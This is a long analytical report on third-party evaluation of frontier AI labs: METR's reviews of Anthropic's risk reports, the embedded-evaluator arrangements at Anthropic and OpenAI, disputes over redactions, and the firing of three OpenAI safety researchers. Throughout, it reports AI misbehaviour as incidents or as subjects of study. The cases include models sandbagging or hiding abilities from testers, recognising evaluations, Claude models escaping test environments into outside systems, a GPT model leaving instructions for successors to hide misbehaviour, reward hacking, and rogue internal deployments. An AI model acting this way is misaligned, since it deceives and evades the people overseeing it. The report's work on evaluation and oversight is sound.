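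If the developer's harness does better, as OpenAI's did, the outside assessors learn how much their own harness was missing. If the assessors' harness does better on dangerous tasks, the developer has left some ability unmeasured, whether through haste, carelessness or intent. If both harnesses produce similarly low scores, the result is harder to interpret, because both teams may lack the same technique or the model may be hiding its ability from both. Fine-tuning the model on examples the developer hasn't seen is then a better use of the assessors' next week than building a third harness.

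A developer can also decline to share its tools. Brundage and colleagues note that participation is voluntary and that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access. They propose a rule from financial auditing, under which an auditor draws an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without good reason. Under this rule, a developer that let outsiders use its best scaffold for programming tests but not for hacking tests would have to explain why. An adverse conclusion has little effect on the company, though, unless a customer, insurer or regulator acts on it.

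## METR's reviews of Anthropic and its place inside the company

Assessors depend on developers for access, but that access can grow. In October 2025, METR was reading Anthropic's documents and sending it questions about them. A year later, six METR staff had Anthropic computers, office space and access to many of the company's internal systems. The main dispute by then was over how much METR could tell the public about what it saw.

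### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A pilot report from the summer of 2025 covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own because it has goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts this conclusion but questions parts of the argument.

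Anthropic gave METR the full report without redactions, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected the argument to depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report. Anthropic answered in writing and in interviews, though METR could not publish the answers to the checklist. METR had its own measurements of these models from earlier work, but its other non-public evidence came from Anthropic, so it could find flaws in the argument more easily than factual errors.

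Some of the disagreements were about what Opus 4 could do. Anthropic had written that the model often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought that a very expensive scaffold, such as one that collects 1,000 answers and picks the most common, might let Opus 4 do hour-long software tasks reliably. Anthropic's system card gave no results from such scaffolds, so it was unknown how much better the model would do with one. METR didn't think this gap changed the conclusion, because such a scaffold would be impractical and because dangerous sabotage would probably take much more ability than an hour-long software task.

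Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 would find it hard to sandbag because the company had trained it intensively to perform reliably. METR wanted to know more about that training, because a model trained mostly on short tasks might still be able to underperform on long ones. Anthropic added that a model would gain little by looking weak, since people would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that a model might hide its ability to mislead researchers about the pace of progress while it waited for a better opportunity.

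An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems between the two versions. One remaining significant issue was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals without stating them in its written reasoning, where Anthropic would look for them. METR considered this unlikely.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of another internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR again found the risk low but worried that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. The worry was reasonable, because UK AISI had found that Opus 4.6 recognised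 most evaluations but rarely mentioned this in its output.

A METR staff member also spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR.

METR's May 2026 review is the most critical of the three. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer show whether a model was below the threshold, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

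METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several faults in the survey. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same unanimous result as sixteen who put it at 1%. The survey's title and headings also suggested that its purpose was to rule the ability out. Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted all five and reported afterwards that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never answered the question directly.

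METR also doubted that employees who had hardly used a model could judge how capable it could be with the best elicitation. Such a survey relies on guesses about the elicitation gap instead of measuring it. Employees who have only tried the model with ordinary tools for a few weeks are likely to base their guesses on what they have seen.

These faults all made a low rating more likely, but METR did not accuse Anthropic of wanting one. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed the five employees hard, although it had seen only summaries of those conversations. Anthropic had told METR about the employee who never answered, which a company trying to hide the problem would have had little reason to do. The survey looks like a hasty substitute for tests that no longer worked.

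METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anyone assessing a model before its release would not have those months of public use as evidence.

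METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, an objection that became important in the autumn. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

The agreement for this review let Anthropic redact sensitive information and veto publication, but Anthropic did neither. METR wrote one version of its review about the risk report as it stood in April and another that allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make, so readers could see what the review had changed. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

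### The Frontier Risk Report

In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR did its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, whereas a review of a risk report starts from the developer's own argument. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

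Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and METR ran its own evaluations. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. Most outside testing covers models about to go on sale, but a company may use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it. An assessor who sees only the commercial product can miss what the company's internal models can already do.

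METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent a draft a week before publication to give notice, and made minor edits in response to comments.

The companies still had considerable influence. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without public notice, so readers can't know whether another company took part and dropped out. Each company could also have METR remove or anonymise non-public details about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions.

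METR was frank about how needing good relations with the companies affected its reporting. It contested relatively few redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a weak claim is normal editing, but if an assessor requires stronger proof for criticism than for praise, readers will see a slightly better picture than the assessor did. Comparisons might also have shown which company tested its models least thoroughly.

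### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and pledged that Anthropic would do so whether or not its competitors did (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training that produced them.

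Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish evidence and conclusions.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

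Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Requires Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Requires no approval, but Anthropic can redact | – |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, which also reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss, is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Developers have less commercial reason to show their models' ability in this area than in any other risk area, and for now SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to report what it finds. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

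CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. UA.News reports that the permitted categories include customer data, privileged legal information and details of model architecture. According to Reuters, METR has no access to these subjects, so redactions there would mainly cover things its staff had learned by accident.

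If Anthropic keeps to such narrow categories, it won't be able to remove a sentence saying that its testers stopped early or left out a standard method. That would be a large improvement on the veto Anthropic held in the spring and on the terms under which METR reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss study.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control in their talks with evaluators, according to two people familiar with the discussions cited in a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

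The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory would carry its secrets to another. One proposal was to have the company's employees watch the evaluators as they worked. This could seriously harm a review, since an employee who knows that a test was rushed may not want to say so in front of a colleague. Another proposal would have barred anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. That restriction seems fairly easy to manage for an organisation with enough staff.

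Anthropic told Reuters that seeking significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before, it said, would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. (OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.)

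Anthropic's reply is compatible with much of what Reuters reported. It disputed that the description fitted every evaluator, and the tiers it announced days later still require the newest evaluators to get approval. A company can reasonably be cautious with people it doesn't know, but this requirement also means that a new assessor has to please the developer before being free to criticise it.

METR published its own proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, to let assessors publish in good time, and to be open about redactions and limits on access (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Under its approach, METR can disclose that a company redacted information and say whether any finding depended significantly on it.

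These proposals bear directly on under-testing. The people who ran a test may remember asking for another two weeks, even if the record contains only the final score. Prompt publication matters because a warning that a test was too weak is much less useful once customers have had the model for months, as readers of METR's gpt-oss review found. If a report notes that a conclusion depends on removed evidence, readers at least know that they can't check the conclusion themselves.

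An assessor with these rights might still hold back. When METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to The Indian Express. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. A contract can't remove that pressure, because the developer can still refuse the next investigation.

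### Accenture's Faculty and the evaluators' letter

In September, before it named METR, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which covers model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings.

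Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

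In September a group of evaluators published an open letter setting out their own minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators want assessors to control their findings, have broad access to the companies and be protected from retaliation. They also say that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet at Anthropic.

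Accenture is very large, so it probably doesn't need Anthropic's fees to survive. The joint business may be a bigger problem, because a report that Anthropic's testing was weak, or that its model was more dangerous than Anthropic had said, could hurt a product that Accenture is helping to sell. No evidence suggests that Faculty has softened a finding, and it may do careful work. But outsiders will find it harder to judge how much weight to give a reassuring report from Faculty.

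Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, which it says rules out holding shares in the company. METR is closer to this ideal because it is funded by donations, not by fees from the companies it assesses. Anthropic is discussing pilots with other non-profits that would also use their own money. Such groups avoid a conflict of interest over fees, but few are likely to have the money for large teams.

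METR's independence has limits too. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from many such assessments if it followed the independence rules for financial auditors. Those rules exist because friendship can influence judgement unintentionally. Applying similar rules strictly to AI assessors would be hard now, because few people outside the industry's social circle know how to elicit a leading model's abilities.

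### Resident bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for his pledge because regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Like a bank supervisor, an assessor working inside an AI company sees confidential records over a long period and can follow decisions as staff make them. An assessor who visits for two weeks before a release learns much less about how the company usually behaves.

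METR differs from bank examiners mainly in authority. Bank examiners in the United States work for a regulator that can legally demand records and order changes, and a bank can't choose friendlier examiners or dismiss the ones it has. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Gyges objected in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The October terms limit what Anthropic can remove from METR's publications while the arrangement lasts, but they don't answer the objection, because no law obliges Anthropic to continue the arrangement.

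Bank examiners also have something definite to check, because a bank has to hold a certain amount of capital and accountants broadly agree on how to count it. By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Tests of hacking or biology are more developed, but the dispute over OpenAI's undisclosed criteria for a "High" rating shows that how to interpret the scores can be just as unsettled.

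METR can publish its findings, whereas bank supervisors normally keep their detailed findings confidential and press for changes in private. METR can't order changes, so its influence comes from publishing, and the rules on redaction matter far more than they would at a bank. If Anthropic removed the reasons for a critical finding, METR would lose much of that influence.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their capacity keeping up with risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results, while also designing their own tests. Krell prefers the arrangement to having none, but he regards it as a pilot and wants the team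 to grow as the models become more capable.

He is right that six people can't review everything Anthropic does, but they may be enough for narrower questions. The blue team in UK AISI's auditing game spent 240 person-hours on its final five models, which six people working 40 hours a week could match in one week. More time would have helped that team, but extra staff would not have given it the reliable ways to spot deception that it lacked. METR, too, could gain more from the right access than from another six people when assessing what one model can do, but the number of people matters much more when checking whether the company as a whole keeps its promises.

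The team can also choose what to examine. Financial auditors check samples of a company's transactions because they can't check them all. Sampling works if the company can't predict the sample and the auditors disclose what they left out. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

### The findings of November 2026

On 5 November METR published two documents about Anthropic, neither of which came from the six-person arrangement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work had begun well before the commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it. By early December METR did not appear to have published any findings from the six-person team. METR was also investigating incidents in which Claude models had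 got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

The longer document is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

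METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many capability tests. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation METR offered was that Anthropic's earlier figures had been too low. If so, weak measurement of older models could have exaggerated the speed-up, which means under-elicitation in one year can distort a company's picture of its progress in the next.

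METR had unusually good data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a list of it that includes scores for unreleased models, sample tasks with answers, the amount AI agents had spent on those tasks, records of training and computing, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some subjects.

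The public saw much less. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

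McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the evidence was commercially valuable and would also have shown other companies how to speed up, which would have increased the danger METR was worried about. The second reason is serious, because publishing a method for faster progress could do harm even if Anthropic had no competitors to fear. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and outsiders can't tell which redactions protected the public and which protected the company.

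The shorter document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August 2026 report. METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also says these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could compare the public August report with a private version. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said it had plausibly exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Overall, METR found that the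 public report understated the acceleration (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

This is the clearest benefit so far of letting METR see internal evidence. METR found the fault by comparing the public and private versions of one document, which a reviewer with only the public version could not have done. The fault was in how Anthropic described a result, not in how thoroughly it tested its models. It is hard to infer deliberate concealment from this, because the private central estimate was also below 2, Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, and Anthropic gave METR the private version. Still, when a company is close to a threshold, rounding a result in the reassuring direction can affect readers in the same way as a weak test.

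### Could METR repeat Anthropic's capability tests?

Amodei describes the evaluators' role mainly as checking whether the company follows its own rules and whether its models have the goals it intended. He does not mention repeating capability tests. Faculty, the assessor with the closer commercial ties, has the clearer mandate to check the scores because its work explicitly includes model evaluations.

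METR can probably repeat some tests. If its staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, they should be able to read the test records, see which scaffold the testers used and rerun the tests with it. That would be more than METR could do with OpenAI's o3. METR has also tested unreleased models, for the Frontier Risk Report and for its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that assessment, but METR approved the final text.

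It is uncertain whether METR can draw out more ability than Anthropic did. Reuters reported no terms on fine-tuning, on versions of the model that don't refuse requests, or on a computing budget. Each of these could change a score near a threshold. The closed architecture may be another obstacle. METR presumably doesn't have the model's weights, since they would reveal much of the architecture. Without them, it would need Anthropic to set up a controlled connection before it could search the model's internal activity for hidden abilities.

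The November assessment was mostly an analysis of data that Anthropic had already collected. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mainly for data analysis. The data included how much the agents had spent on each task. Such figures can help reveal under-elicitation, because a score that was still rising when the money ran out would probably have risen further with a bigger budget.

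The embedded staff may be most useful for finding out why a score was low. They can ask the testers what they would have done with more time, and look for messages in which someone proposed fine-tuning and someone else declined. This evidence could show whether the cause was carelessness or a lack of time, which METR could not determine from outside. It could also expose a developer that trained a model to hide an ability. If a model underperformed on its own initiative, there would be no such evidence, so METR would still have to train the model on good examples and see whether its score rose.

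Even a small team could discourage thin testing by rerunning a few tests chosen at random. Suppose Anthropic runs 20 dangerous-capability tests on a model and METR repeats three at random, using its own scaffold and fine-tuning. If five of the 20 were weak, METR would have a 60% chance of picking at least one. If only one was weak, the chance would be 15%, and METR would do better to start with the test whose score was closest to a threshold.

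## OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei pledged to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that builds tools for examining models' internal workings). The four will see more than outside testers of GPT-4 or o3 did, but less than an employee would. Checking OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities is not the main task of any of them.

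The first phase focuses on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developer intends, and on the safeguards around models during training and internal use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes common protocols for on-site work, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. In practice, the terms differ a good deal between assessors.

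### Transluce's terms

Of the four assessors, Transluce has described its conditions in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI runs many of its alignment tests as fixed sets of tasks, some of which check whether an agent attacks systems outside its assignment, takes destructive actions or hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing. Transluce wants to find out how much misbehaviour such tests miss.

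Transluce can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read their raw written reasoning. It can also see selected alignment tests, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and it can use some of its own tests. It has to ask OpenAI for anything else, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for, which requests OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

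Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable because these staff will see confidential information, but a company could interpret "conflict of interest" broadly enough to exclude a critic. Transluce has promised to report refused requests for access, but that promise does not mention rejected staff.

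If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce raises the matter with its OpenAI contact, then with executives, then with the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce may say publicly if the redactions significantly affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

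The ban on publishing internal results could matter more than the redactions. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests reliably catch deception in released models but miss it in a newer, more capable internal one. The public report could include only the result for released models, so readers would be reassured about tests that had failed on the model where they mattered most. The committee would know the full result and could press OpenAI to improve the tests, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done so.

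### Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire

Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. The worry has some basis in an earlier OpenAI finding, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during its training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

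Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. To examine the first claim, Apollo will get selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records and access to researchers who can explain them. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

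OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

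Apollo plans two reports, one about training and one about tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unflattering.

METR's agreement is less settled, and OpenAI describes parts of it as intentions. In the first of two planned assessments, METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors had missed. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access and could sample checkpoints, read training and test transcripts, and design its own elicitation experiments. The two have only a preliminary agreement on the second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring, following a similar exercise they carried out recently.

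OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Goodfire's role resembles consulting more than auditing. Its researchers will use their software to analyse the internal workings of models during training, and will help OpenAI monitor training, fix unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that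 Goodfire declined. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire's public reports would still be a by-product of its work for OpenAI.

The table compares the agreements. A dash marks a term that published reports don't specify for that assessor.

| | Transluce | Apollo Research | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do OpenAI's alignment tests miss? | Do models subvert controls, and would anyone notice? | What misbehaviour occurs in the largest reinforcement learning run? How good is the monitoring? | What goes wrong inside models during training? |
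| Staff | – | Six | – | – |
| Duration | Six weeks | Four months | – | – |
| Access | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and code, monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Payment | None | – | None, under METR's general policy | – |
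| OpenAI approves the assessor's staff | Yes | – | – | – |
| Talking to employees | – | Only those OpenAI has authorised, or with its involvement | – | – |
| Publication | Own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Two reports, with redactions and limits on what employees say | – | Some findings, with OpenAI's researchers as main audience |

None of the four assessors appeared to have published results from the pilot by early December. Transluce's six weeks will run into January 2027, and Apollo did not announce a starting date.

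### "Employee-like access"

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in the same radio report that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and couldn't read company messages would struggle to do the job.

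On Slack, an assessor might learn that a test had crashed twice or that an employee thought the result was wrong. Von Arx also values interviews because employees can point out what researchers are missing, which researchers can't learn by requesting a document.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms. It also reports that Transluce can talk only to OpenAI researchers the company has approved in advance. That restriction is uncertain, because Transluce mentions approval of its own staff in its announcement but gives no rule for talking to OpenAI's staff, though the general criticism holds either way.

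OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to important safety claims.

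Ahmad's point has some merit. Six people working full time for four months amount to about 500 person-days. When three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site over three visits, or at most 18 person-days. They had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A small team that studies one question for months may well learn more about it than a team with full access for a week.

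But Altman promised more than a series of narrow studies. The missing standards would have been easier to accept as a reason for starting small if OpenAI had described the pilot as a first step towards what he promised. Instead, OpenAI linked the pilot to a voluntary agreement it had signed at the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from the pledge. He still welcomes the pilot because he considers the assessors credible and their questions valuable.

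OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, and Transluce says it and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, although they haven't settled the details. For now, OpenAI's terms give outsiders less access than METR's six staff have at Anthropic.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October.

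The three made their accounts public on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, they said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

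Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said that she had earlier needed the inbox for her work, and that she could not get the company's technical staff to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces its statement, which refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also told reporters that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside group. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. It also promised to announce its contracts with outside assessors within weeks, and did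 so.

Earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. But outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the company's evidence. METR, which might know more about what Korbak shared, declined to comment. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee whose job is to explain internal events to investigators could easily say something that the company considers confidential, especially if its rules are vague.

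None of the three appears to have accused OpenAI of weakening its capability tests. Korbak thought he was really dismissed for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Even so, employees who saw the case may be less willing to tell an assessor that a colleague had asked for another month or that managers had dropped a method. The researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI's new procedures could help a little, since employees whom the company has authorised to talk to Apollo are less likely to get into trouble for doing so. Employees who are not authorised face a harder choice than before about whether to share unwelcome information.

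### Scope, refused access and redactions

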